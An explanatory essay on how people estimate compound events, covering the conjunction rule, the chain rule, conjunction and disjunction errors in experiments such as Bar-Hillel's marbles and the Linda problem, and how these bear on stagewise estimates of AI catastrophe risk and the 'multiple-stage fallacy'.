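# Holistic and Decomposed Estimates of Compound Events: The Conjunction Fallacy, the Multiple-Stage Fallacy and the Probability of AI Catastrophe

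## What a compound event is, and the two ways to estimate one

A compound event combines simpler events with "and" or "or". Rain on both Saturday and Sunday is a compound event, and so is the failure of at least one of an aircraft's four engines. A forecaster can estimate the probability of such an event directly, or estimate the probabilities of its parts and calculate the probability of the whole from them. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the early 1970s, at first with marbles and gambles, and later with stories about people and world affairs.

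Many of the events that planners care about are compound. A new product succeeds only if a long series of steps all go right, while a nuclear reactor malfunctions if any one of its essential components fails. Arguments about catastrophe from artificial intelligence, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, can have the same structure. Some people estimate the probability of such a catastrophe in a single judgment. Others list the steps that would lead to it and multiply their probabilities. The two methods often give different answers, and people disagree about which to believe.

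### Chains and alternatives

A bag contains marbles, 90% of them red and the rest white. Someone draws a marble at random seven times, putting it back after each draw. "All seven are red" is a conjunctive event, meaning that it happens only if all its parts happen. Its probability is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.478. That is slightly worse than a coin flip, even though each draw is very likely to be red.

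"At least one is white" is a disjunctive event, meaning that it happens if at least one of its parts happens. Seven draws produce either all reds or at least one white, so the probability is 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. If the colours are swapped, so that the bag is 10% red, the chance of at least one red in seven draws is also 0.522, slightly better than even.

A forecaster can find the probability of any disjunctive event by subtracting from 1 the probability that none of its alternatives happens. The forecaster can therefore describe the same uncertainty either as a set of alternatives ("at least one part fails") or as a chain ("every part works").

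### The rules that connect the parts to the whole

Adding a requirement to an event can never make it more probable. Under this principle, called the conjunction rule, P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, derive the rule by treating an event as a set of possibilities. Every way for A and B both to happen is also a way for A to happen, so A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. The rule holds whether or not A and B influence each other.

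To get an exact figure for the combined event, a forecaster needs conditional probability, the probability of one event supposing that another has happened. A traveller may have a 5% chance of missing a connecting flight, but a far higher chance if the first flight lands an hour late. The notation P(B|A) means the probability of B supposing A. To estimate it, the forecaster imagines that A has happened, considers what they would learn from that, and then judges how likely B is.

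The chain rule uses these conditional probabilities to build up a conjunctive event of any length. For three parts:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A and B)

The first factor is an ordinary probability, and each later factor is a probability given that all the earlier events have happened. The table below uses marble draws to show how much this condition matters. In each row, every draw considered on its own has a 0.9 chance of being red.

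| Arrangement | Chance that the seventh draw is red, after six reds | Chance of seven reds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten marbles, nine of them red; each goes back after its draw | 0.90 | 0.478 |
| Ten marbles, nine of them red; none goes back | 0.75 | 0.300 |
| A coin flip picks one of two bags, all red or 80% red; marbles go back | 0.96 | 0.605 |
| One bag, all red with probability 0.9, otherwise all white | 1.00 | 0.900 |

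Multiplying seven 0.9s gives the right answer only in the first row. In the coin-flip row the product is too low, because each red marble is evidence that the coin picked the better bag, so later draws should get higher probabilities than earlier ones. When the marbles are not put back, the product is too high, because each red drawn leaves fewer reds behind. The figures 0.3 and 0.9 are also the limits on the overall probability for any seven requirements that each have a 90% chance on their own. Only the dependence among the requirements determines where in that range the answer lies.

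In a real chain of steps, success at the early steps can make success at the later ones more or less likely. Whatever made the early steps of a project succeed, such as a good team or a rich sponsor, will often help with the later ones. But early steps can also use up money and time that the later ones need.

The remaining rule covers events that can come about by several routes. If the routes cannot occur together, their probabilities add. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, take the example of a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade, which might come with or without an oil embargo:

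P(crisis) = P(crisis|embargo) · P(embargo) + P(crisis|no embargo) · P(no embargo)

As an invented example, suppose an embargo has probability 0.2, and a crisis has probability 0.7 if there is an embargo and 0.1 if there isn't. The probability of a crisis is then (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. A forecaster who stops after multiplying 0.2 by 0.7 has found the probability of both an embargo and a crisis, but has left out the 0.08 probability of a crisis without an embargo, which is more than a third of the total.

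### Judging the whole, or judging the parts

A holistic estimate is a single judgment of the probability of the whole compound event. In the energy example, Lindley and colleagues describe a person who considers the energy situation, the economy and the international scene, and then makes an intuitive estimate. A forecaster computes a decomposed estimate from separate judgments of the parts. When the parts are successive steps and the forecaster multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, the result is a stagewise product.

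The chain rule follows from the laws of probability. A coherent judge, one whose probabilities together obey those laws, must therefore reach the same number by both methods, however little the judge knows about the subject.

People often give a compound event a probability that differs from the one implied by their estimates of its parts. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who gives a 0.4 chance of rain tomorrow and a 0.8 chance of rain the day after if tomorrow is wet, but puts the chance of rain on both days at 0.2. The first two numbers imply 0.32. The three probabilities are incoherent, meaning they cannot all be right, but we can't tell from them alone which one is wrong. The meteorologist could restore coherence by raising the joint probability to 0.32, lowering the conditional one to 0.5, lowering tomorrow's chance to 0.25, or moving all three a little, and each of these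 changes would give a different forecast.

The fault has a price if the meteorologist is willing to bet at these odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out, anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Here is one such set:

- The meteorologist sells, for $20, a ticket that pays $100 if both days are wet.
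- The meteorologist buys, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if the second day is wet, with a full refund if the first day is dry.
- The meteorologist buys, for $32, a ticket that pays $80 if the first day is wet.

All three prices match the stated probabilities. The meteorologist loses $12 whether the first day is dry, the first is wet and the second dry, or both are wet. This sure loss is the gap between 0.32 and 0.20 multiplied by the $100 stake. The bookmaker can collect it without knowing anything about the weather, so the loss is not evidence about the weather.

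Specialists also give inconsistent probabilities. One of the 1978 report's three authors estimated how likely another was to die from each of four causes: 0.33 for heart failure, 0.27 for cancer, 0.23 for any other disease and 0.12 for an unnatural death. These cover every possibility, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.95. The report compares such a judge to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances do not fit together as plane geometry requires. The surveyor can measure again and average out the errors, but a person asked the same question twice will probably remember the first answer.

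Agreement between the two methods does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a person who believes that tails becomes more likely after each run of heads. That person's probabilities for a series of coin tosses can be coherent, so that multiplying the probabilities for each toss gives the same figure as their estimate for the whole series. The probabilities are still wrong, because earlier tosses don't affect later ones.

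### Incoherence, bias and the conjunction fallacy

Writers on this subject often run together three kinds of error that require different evidence.

Incoherence is a conflict among a person's own answers, and you can detect it without knowing the true probabilities. Bias is a systematic departure from the true probability, so measuring it requires cases where the truth is known. The conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, is a form of incoherence that can appear even when people only rank two events and give no numbers. In the best-known example, the Linda problem, most people judge it more probable that a woman is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller.

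A judge can commit the conjunction fallacy while underestimating the conjunctive event, so the fallacy does not prove that people overestimate such events. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, give an example with two boxes, one with 50% black marbles and the other with 80%. The chance of drawing a black marble from both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A judge who rates the boxes correctly and puts the double draw at 0.45 has overestimated it without committing the fallacy, since 0.45 is still below 0.5. Another judge thinks black has a 0.30 chance from the first box and puts the double draw at 0.35. This judge has committed the fallacy, since 0.35 is above the 0.30 they gave the first box, but has underestimated the true probability of 0.40.

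When Nilsson and colleagues reviewed the field, they found hundreds of studies of conjunctive judgments, nearly all of which tested whether people's answers were coherent. They knew of none devoted solely to whether the answers matched real chances, though a few had touched on it and had commonly found overestimates. The large literature on the conjunction fallacy is therefore good evidence that people break the conjunction rule, but much less direct evidence about conjunctive overestimation, which means judging a conjunctive event more probable than it really is.

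### Two opposed claims

The first claim is that holistic estimates, in which people judge a compound event with one number, tend to be too high for a chain of requirements and too low for a set of alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman made this case in 1973, relying partly on a gambling experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published as *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). They concluded that planners are too optimistic and that people underrate the chance of failure in complex systems.

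The opposing claim is that people who list many steps, give each a middling probability and multiply tend to underestimate the event's probability, and that they can push the estimate for almost any event towards zero by adding steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this error the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a 2016 post and advised against the whole style of reasoning.

Both claims could be true, since they concern different procedures, but both predict that a holistic estimate will be higher than a stagewise one. Suppose someone's holistic estimate of a conjunctive event is 30% and their stagewise product is 5%. The first claim implies that the 30% is too high, and the second that the 5% is too low. Either error would produce this gap, so the gap doesn't favor one claim over the other.

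This is not very difficult with marbles, because anyone can compute the right answer. Lindley and colleagues list three tests for a probability. The first is comparison with reality, through calculation or observed frequencies, which works for a royal flush in poker or an accident on the highway. The second is calibration, which means that it should rain on about two-thirds of the days when a meteorologist announces a two-thirds chance of rain. The third is coherence. They add that the first test is impossible in most cases of interest.

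A catastrophe from AI is an extreme case of this. There are no past instances from which to calculate a frequency, and a forecaster cannot build up a score on an event that would happen at most once. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody could score the forecasts afterward. If a given date passes without a catastrophe, that single outcome does little to show whether 3% or 30% was the better forecast. Coherence is the only one of the three tests that can be applied directly to such an estimate, and a failure of coherence does not show which number to change. Evidence about the direction of the error has to come from other tasks with known answers.

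The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five conditional steps to estimate a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, kills or disempowers everyone. He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, writing that people also go wrong by failing to multiply and that "Errors are possible in both directions." The alignment researcher Max Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages is not enough to avoid the fallacy. Both accept the chain rule, but they disagree about whether people who try to suppose that all the earlier steps have happened really manage to do so. You can't tell from the 2.6% figure alone whether Bentham's Bulldog managed it.

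## Judging a chain of chance events in one step

Bar-Hillel tested holistic judgments with bags of marbles, where the true chances can be calculated. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, participants chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman describe three kinds of bet from the experiment. In the bets with seven draws, each marble goes back into the bag before the next.

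| Bet | What wins | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One draw from a bag that is 50% red comes up red | 0.50 |
| Conjunctive | Seven draws from a bag that is 90% red all come up red | 0.48 |
| Disjunctive | At least one of seven draws from a bag that is 10% red comes up red | 0.52 |

A significant majority preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one, and people also preferred the simple bet to the disjunctive one. This was the reverse of how the bets ranked by their true chances of winning.

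If someone wants to win and turns down a 50% chance in favour of seven reds in a row, they presumably think the seven reds have a better than 50% chance. We can't infer from the choice how much better, since a person who put it at 51% and a person who put it at 85% would both take the bet. Inferring beliefs from bets also carries some risk. *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2013) found that people value a multi-stage lottery differently from a simple lottery with the same overall chance of winning. A dislike of multi-stage bets could explain why people avoided the disjunctive bet, but not why they took the conjunctive one, which also has seven stages.

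*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) describes a similar result that Slovic obtained in 1969 with two gambles that were equally likely to pay. One paid if a single event happened, and the other paid only if four events all happened, each more likely than the single event. For example, if the single event had a 24% chance, each of the four would have a 70% chance. People were much less willing to play the gamble on the single event.

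### Asking for numbers

In his own study, Fischhoff measured the size of the error by showing people sets of three spinners, like those in children's games, and asking for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the dark area. The twelve sets had true probabilities of 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002. Some people saw only the spinners. Others imagined winning $100 if all three arrows landed in the dark, and some of these read that the spinners would turn one after another, with the game ending at the first miss. A last group saw three percentages instead of spinners. The average answers were about the same in all versions.

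Only 22.3% of participants obeyed the conjunction rule in all twelve sets, never rating a set as likelier than its least likely spinner. The true probabilities averaged 0.048 across the sets. Fischhoff sorted participants by how often they broke the rule. The 45.2% who broke it at most twice gave estimates averaging 0.068, while the 26.7% who broke it ten times or more gave estimates averaging 0.342.

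Even the better group's average answer for the rarest events, the 0.002 sets, was at least five times too high. Some of this may be a general difficulty with very small numbers, since people also overestimated the smallest probabilities on single spinners. Otherwise they judged single spinners fairly accurately, with little difference between the two groups, so most of the error came from combining the parts.

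Nilsson and colleagues tested whether people judge compound events better when they know the component events well. Twenty-nine students in Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five coloured boxes. The draws matched each box's proportions exactly, so the students had seen enough to work out every probability. They then estimated the chance of drawing a certain kind of marble from one box, or a certain pair of marbles from two boxes. More accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. Afterwards they repeated the whole procedure.

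The students' estimates for pairs were on average 0.18 too high in the first round and 0.17 too high in the second, while their estimates for single draws were off by only 0.03 and 0.04. With experience, the correlation between the estimated and true probabilities of the pairs rose from 0.41 to 0.62, which means the students got better at telling likelier pairs from less likely ones. In both rounds, about half of their estimates for pairs broke the conjunction rule.

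A second experiment, with 41 students, tested a memory aid. All of them watched draws from four boxes and stated the chance of drawing a coloured marble from each. While judging the pairs, 20 students could see their stated chances written on the boxes on the screen, and the other 21 had to remember them. Over three rounds, students with the aid overestimated pairs by an average of 0.08, and those without it by 0.20. The correlation between estimated and true chances was 0.71 with the aid and 0.38 without it.

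The aid helped some students more than others. By the last round, eight of the 20 students who had it broke the conjunction rule on fewer than 10% of trials, while six broke it on more than 90%. Those six were very consistent from one round to the next, so they were probably not guessing. They seem to have combined the two numbers in front of them by some rule other than multiplication.

Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, were interested in situations where someone must choose correctly at each of several more or less independent stages, such as picking a means of transport for each leg of a journey. Fischhoff counts their study among those that found substantial overestimation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, varied whether events were repeatable or unique, whether their parts were causally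 linked, and whether people answered in percentages or in chances. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, and that all of them lead to overestimation.

### At least one success

Bar-Hillel's bets also suggest that people underrate disjunctive events, and Fischhoff found the same error when he asked for numerical estimates. After people had judged his twelve sets of spinners, he asked for the probability that at least one set would come up with all three arrows in the dark. The correct answer is 0.455. People who had overestimated each set should have given a higher figure, but every group's estimate was lower than its own twelve answers implied. The answers of those who most often broke the conjunction rule implied that at least one success was virtually certain.

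People also make a simpler mistake, which can be spotted without calculation. They judge "A or B" less probable than A, even though it includes every case of A and so must be at least as probable. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) asked about a hundred people, mostly students, university staff and clients of a law office, to rank A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" by probability. For example, A might be that American carmakers would raise prices by at least $25, and B that the Detroit Tigers would finish with a better record than the Cleveland Indians. On each problem, more than half ranked "A or B" below at least one of its parts.

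People may have taken "or" to mean "one or the other but not both", which would make it legitimate to rank "A or B" as less likely than A. Carlson and Yates tested this on 174 students in Ohio by writing "A or B, or both" in one version of the questionnaire. The wording made no detectable difference, and people made the error more than 80% of the time. Earlier researchers disagreed about how common the error is, and some found few cases. The students ranked events with no known probability, so the results are evidence of incoherence but not direct evidence of underestimation.

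How much people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen depends on how the experimenter describes the events. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, first repeated the marble result with adults online. Participants imagined a jar with 19 blue marbles and one red one, and 20 draws with the marble put back each time. The chance of drawing red at least once is about 64%, but 74 of 100 people preferred a simple bet with a 60% chance of winning to a bet on drawing red. When asked to estimate the chance of drawing red, people gave 42% on average. The average was 38% for both a jar of 100 marbles with 100 draws and a jar of 300 marbles with 300 draws.

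Yousif and Keil then replaced the jar with a button that has a 1 in 100 chance of giving a prize each time someone presses it. Pressing it 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one prize, almost the same as with the jar. This time 71 people out of 100 preferred the 100 presses to a simple bet with a 65% chance. When others estimated the chance, their average answers were 19 to 31 points higher than for the jars and close to the true figure. Another group divided 100% among no prize, one prize and two or more, and gave 25% to no prize, though the true figure is 37%. A group that did the same for the jar gave 62% to drawing no red, though the true figure is 36%.

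Yousif and Keil suggest that people treat the button as a reservoir of prizes that must pay out about once in every hundred presses. Putting the marble back in the jar reminds people that each draw starts afresh, but pressing the button doesn't. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Whatever the cause, people don't always underestimate disjunctive events, so the error found with marbles can't be assumed to hold for every set of alternatives.

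### How people might reach these answers

Tversky and Kahneman explain the marble results by anchoring, which means starting from some initial number and adjusting it too little. Someone judging the chance of seven reds in a row starts from the 0.9 chance of a single red and moves down, but not far enough. If they cover half the distance to the right answer, 0.48, they stop at 0.69. For at least one red from the bag that is 10% red, they start at 0.10, and the same adjustment towards the right answer, 0.52, takes them only to 0.31.

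The person therefore ranks the conjunctive bet (0.69) above the simple one (0.50) and the simple one above the disjunctive one (0.31), just as Bar-Hillel's participants did. Anyone who covers less than about 95% of the distance, not only someone who covers half, will choose the worse bet both times, because the true chances of the conjunctive and disjunctive bets are so close to 0.50.

Other evidence also indicates that people adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so the group that began with the large numbers started higher. Stopping too near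 the starting point also explains the marble result, where the estimates were too high, because multiplying probabilities makes the product shrink instead of grow.

Averaging is a different explanation. On this account people don't start a calculation and leave it unfinished, but use a rule that could never give the right answer. Nilsson and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to the less likely part:

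estimate of (A and B) = 0.8 × (the lower probability) + 0.2 × (the higher probability)

For the earlier pair of boxes, with 50% and 80% black marbles, the rule gives (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.56, well above the true 0.40. The result is never below the lower probability, so anyone who estimates this way will violate the conjunction rule whenever the two probabilities differ. The estimates still put pairs in roughly the right order, because a pair with an unlikely part gets a low score. This fits the finding that the students ranked pairs better with experience while their estimates stayed too high.

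In the first Basel experiment, the weighted average predicted the estimates of 74% of the analysed students better than multiplication did, and 62% in the second round. In the memory-aid experiment, it did better for 18 of the 21 students who had to remember the numbers, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see them. So multiplication described a fair number of people better, particularly when they could see the numbers. Some psychologists attribute such errors to random noise in people's estimates. If that were the main cause, the students who answered most erratically should have broken the conjunction rule most often, but in the first experiment they did not.

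Carlson and Yates propose that people judge "A or B" by a similar average. If A has a 0.7 chance and B a 0.3 chance, an equally weighted average puts "A or B" at 0.5, but the true probability is at least 0.7. People who average will rank "A or B" between A and B in likelihood. This was the most common ranking in eight of the nine comparisons in their second study.

Bar-Hillel's bets don't distinguish anchoring from averaging. Someone who averages seven 0.9s gets 0.9 and takes the conjunctive bet, and so does someone who anchors on 0.9. Longer chains can help distinguish the two explanations, because the average of any number of 0.9s is still 0.9, while an anchored person can adjust further as the chain gets longer.

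Fischhoff built each overall probability from several different sets of spinners. Three spinners with a 0.5 chance each have a 0.125 chance of all landing in the dark area, and so do three with chances of about 0.25, 0.59 and 0.84. The uneven set has the higher average, so someone who simply averaged the chances would rate it as more likely. But the participants who mostly respected the conjunction rule gave the evenly divided sets about twice the probability of the most uneven ones. They seem to have paid most attention to the least likely spinner.

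Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2019) propose in *An account of subjective probability judgment for joint events* that most people judge "A and B" by starting from the less likely part and "A or B" by starting from the more likely one. In their theory, people then adjust up or down by a nearly random amount, and the other part plays no obvious role.

The rule for "or" provides a test of the theory. It says that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), which rearranges to P(A or B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A and B). A coherent person must therefore put "A or B" as far above A as they put "A and B" below B. For example, if A has a 0.8 chance, B has a 0.5 chance and both together have a 0.4 chance, then "A or B" has a 0.9 chance, and both gaps are 0.1. Fisk and colleagues gave people descriptions of fictitious characters, including Linda, and asked for the probabilities of statements about them. The two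 gaps were unrelated, as they should be if each comes from its own haphazard adjustment. Since nobody knows the true probabilities for such characters, this is evidence about how people reach their answers, not about whether the answers are too high.

Some people may use an even cruder rule. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which many people seemed to add the chances at successive stages when they should have multiplied them. For two stages with a 1 in 4 chance each, adding gives 1 in 2 and multiplying gives 1 in 16. Yousif and Keil saw a pattern consistent with this in their pilot data. When asked about 20 draws with a 1 in 20 chance each, many people answered either 100%, which is the sum of the chances, or 5%, which is their average. The final version of the task included a hint that neither answer was right.

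### From marbles to events that happen once

Elections and product launches happen once, and their parts are rarely independent. People seem to combine the probabilities of such events much as they do those of other events. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012), Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird predicted that people estimating the chance that two unique events both happen would tend to split the difference between the events' separate probabilities. When those probabilities differ, this makes the two events together seem more likely than the less likely one alone, which is impossible. Two experiments found this error, including when people answered in words such as "highly improbable". *Naive Probability* (2014), by the same researchers, develops the theory further, with Hillary Clinton becoming president of the United States as one example.

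Nilsson and colleagues also describe an early study by Wyer, who asked participants for the probabilities that a person has attribute A, has attribute B, and has both. The participants' estimates for both followed the product of their two separate estimates very closely, but were systematically higher.

It is harder to tell whether such answers are too high when the events aren't independent draws, because one event may make the other more likely. Suppose a company has a 0.5 chance of getting a licence and a 0.8 chance of getting funding. If neither affects the other, the chance of getting both is 0.40. If investors always fund a company that gets the licence, the chance is 0.50. An estimate of 0.45 may therefore be an error or reflect a sensible belief that the licence would help with funding. An estimate of 0.56, which the weighted average gives, must be wrong, because the chance of getting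 both can't exceed the 0.5 chance of getting the licence.

In a longer chain too, the more success at one step raises the chance of success at the others, the less averaging the steps' probabilities will inflate the estimate. If this effect is strong enough, multiplying the separate probabilities may be a worse mistake than averaging them.

For this reason, the sizes of the errors don't transfer to forecasts about a company or a war. The Basel students overestimated pairs by about 0.18, but those were pairs of independent draws, and most of the true probabilities were well above zero. Fischhoff's results suggest that the error for rare events is better expressed as a multiple of the true probability. When the true chance was 0.002, even his more careful participants gave an average answer at least five times too high.

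In marble experiments, the experimenter also tells people the chance of each draw, or lets them watch enough draws to learn it, and then names the combination to judge. Someone who judges a one-off event as a whole may never have thought about its steps separately. Without a probability for any step, it is unclear what they would anchor on or average, so the explanations that work for marbles don't settle how they reach their estimate.

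## Judging a detailed story: the Linda problem and whether the parts are shown

Forecasters judging a one-off event often start from a description, such as a character sketch or an account of how a war might begin. Tversky and Kahneman studied such judgments in the 1983 paper that sets out the conjunction rule.

Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman, Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she worried a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which of two statements was more probable: "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". By the conjunction rule, the longer statement can't be more probable, but 85% chose it.

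Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is representativeness, their name for judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller". They asked 88 other students to rank the statements purely by resemblance, and 85% put the feminist bank teller between the feminist and the bank teller. That ranking is reasonable, because extra detail can make a description a better likeness, but it is a mistake to use it as a ranking by probability. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the character sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination below its parts.

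Experts made the error too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more probable than the untypical symptom alone.

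### Stories about the future

In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students for the probabilities of events in 1983. Half of them judged a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The average answers were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. (These are geometric means, which a few very large answers distort less than they distort an ordinary average.)

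Three months later they repeated the test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union sometime in 1983, and gave 0.14% on average. The others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete suspension of relations, and gave 0.47%.

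Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a plausible cause raises the estimate because people find it easier to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and that higher figure acts as an anchor. They tested the role of the causal link by asking about Mr. F., a man drawn at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., only 29% of another group made the equivalent error.

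### Too high for the story, or too low for the event?

The two groups of forecasters can't both have been right, because an invasion followed by a break in relations is one way for relations to break. If the people who read about Poland were right, the chance of a break was at least 0.47%, more than three times the other group's figure. If other ways for relations to break made up half the total chance, that chance was 0.94%, almost seven times the other group's figure.

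We can't tell from the gap alone which group made the error. Suppose the true chance of a break was 0.6%, and the chance of both an invasion of Poland and a break was 0.4%. Then the people who read about Poland were nearly right, and those who judged the break alone were more than four times too low, perhaps because they didn't think of an invasion. Now suppose the true chances were 0.15% and 0.05%. Then the people who judged the break alone were nearly right, and the story led the other group to an estimate about nine times too high. Neither event happened in 1983, which is consistent with both cases.

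Tversky and Kahneman limit their claim in the same way, saying only that people overestimate events that fit a description, underestimate events that don't, or do both.

A forecaster needs to know whether a detailed story inflated the estimate or pointed to a route to the event that people had overlooked. The forecaster should lower the probability of the story in the first case and raise the probability of the event in the second. Naming such routes is called unpacking, and it tends to raise estimates whether or not they were too low.

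In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, the lower estimate seems to be the mistaken one. They asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, although every such "ing" word has an "n" there. Students given a minute to list such words produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words and only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter. People estimating the wider class apparently failed to think of its most obvious members.

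A similar pattern appears in an example about a crime. Students read about a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. In one group, 23% ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict. In another group, the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tends to have this effect when the motive is plausible but doesn't come to mind from the outcome alone. We would expect this if people who judge the bare event overlook some of its causes.

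In the Linda problem, people seem to overestimate the probability of the combined event. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked groups of American adults about 100 people like Linda. On average, one group estimated that 10 were bank tellers, and another estimated that 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. Bank tellers make up well under 1% of American workers, and nothing in the description suggests that Linda is especially likely to be one. Both estimates are therefore probably too high, and the second is further off.

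A detailed scenario may be useful even though it is a poor basis for a probability. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against relying on them as the main way to assess probabilities. A lawyer who adds a guessed motive, or an analyst who adds a plausible cause, makes the account more convincing but less likely to be entirely true.

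### The whole and its parts, apart or side by side

Researchers can ask people to judge the whole and its parts separately or jointly. In separate evaluation, different people usually judge each, as at the Istanbul congress. In joint evaluation, the same person sees them side by side. Tversky and Kahneman expected the error in separate evaluation, but thought people who saw both would notice the overlap and correct themselves.

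They tested this by having people rank statements about Linda by probability, from 1 for the most probable. Some students with no background in statistics saw a list with either the feminist bank teller or the two simple statements, but not all three. The feminist bank teller's average rank was 3.3 and the bank teller's was 4.4. Students who saw all the statements together gave the same average ranks, and 89% of them broke the conjunction rule. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability, did only slightly better, with 85% breaking the rule.

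Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the overlap harder to miss.

| What people did | Share who rated the feminist bank teller as likelier |
|---|---|
| Ranked eight statements, including both | 89% of 88 |
| Chose the more probable of the two | 85% of 142 |
| Rated each of the two on a nine-point scale | 82% of 119 |
| Rated each, with the simple one reading "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% of 75 |
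| Chose which of the two to bet on for a hypothetical $10 | 56% of 60 |
| Rated each on the nine-point scale, after several statistics courses | 36% of 64 |

The statistical training in the last row helped only when the overlap between the two descriptions was obvious. In separate evaluation, the doctoral students gave almost the same ranks as the beginners, so their training had not changed how likely a feminist bank teller seemed to them. It had given them a rule for correcting that impression, which they used when the question reminded them of it.

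The difference between answering both questions and answering only one was clearer when Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, asked about numbers of people. Stanford students considered 1,000 women who fit Linda's description and estimated how many were bank tellers, how many were bank tellers and active feminists, or both. Among the 36 students who answered both questions, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. When separate groups each answered one question, the median estimate was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and above 50 for feminist bank tellers.

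Kahneman and Tversky wrote that paper in reply to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who, as they read him, dismissed comparisons between groups because no individual in them has made an error. They answered that a drug trial can show one drug to be better than another even though no patient took both. They conceded that no particular person in such an experiment can be accused of the error, but they think the experiment shows that people are disposed to answer the two questions inconsistently. Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist who has criticised this research, later argued that such comparisons can lead to absurd conclusions and call for caution, especially when the aim is to test whether people's judgments are consistent.

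Separate evaluation is also closer to how people encounter such questions outside the laboratory. A physician or political analyst usually considers one event and isn't given the broader event that contains it for comparison. Surveys can work the same way, as when researchers ask different AI experts differently worded versions of a question about AI catastrophe. If the answers differ between wordings, each expert may still have been consistent.

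### The order of the questions, and counting people

Even in joint evaluation, people make large conjunction errors more often when they judge the whole before the parts. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) collects results from 60 experimental conditions in which people rated two events and their combination. In seven of the 24 conditions where people rated the combination first (29%), its average rating was more than 0.10 above that of the less likely part. The same happened in five of the 36 conditions where they rated the parts first (14%).

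The large errors all occurred when one event seemed likely and the other unlikely, as with Linda. In one set of conditions, people on average rated the parts 0.77 and 0.23 and the combination 0.38. When both parts seemed likely (0.76 and 0.69), they rated the combination 0.67, and when both seemed unlikely (0.28 and 0.19), they rated it 0.18. The last two combination ratings obey the conjunction rule but are well above the products of the parts, 0.52 and 0.05, so they may still be overestimates unless people had good reason to think that one event made the other much more likely.

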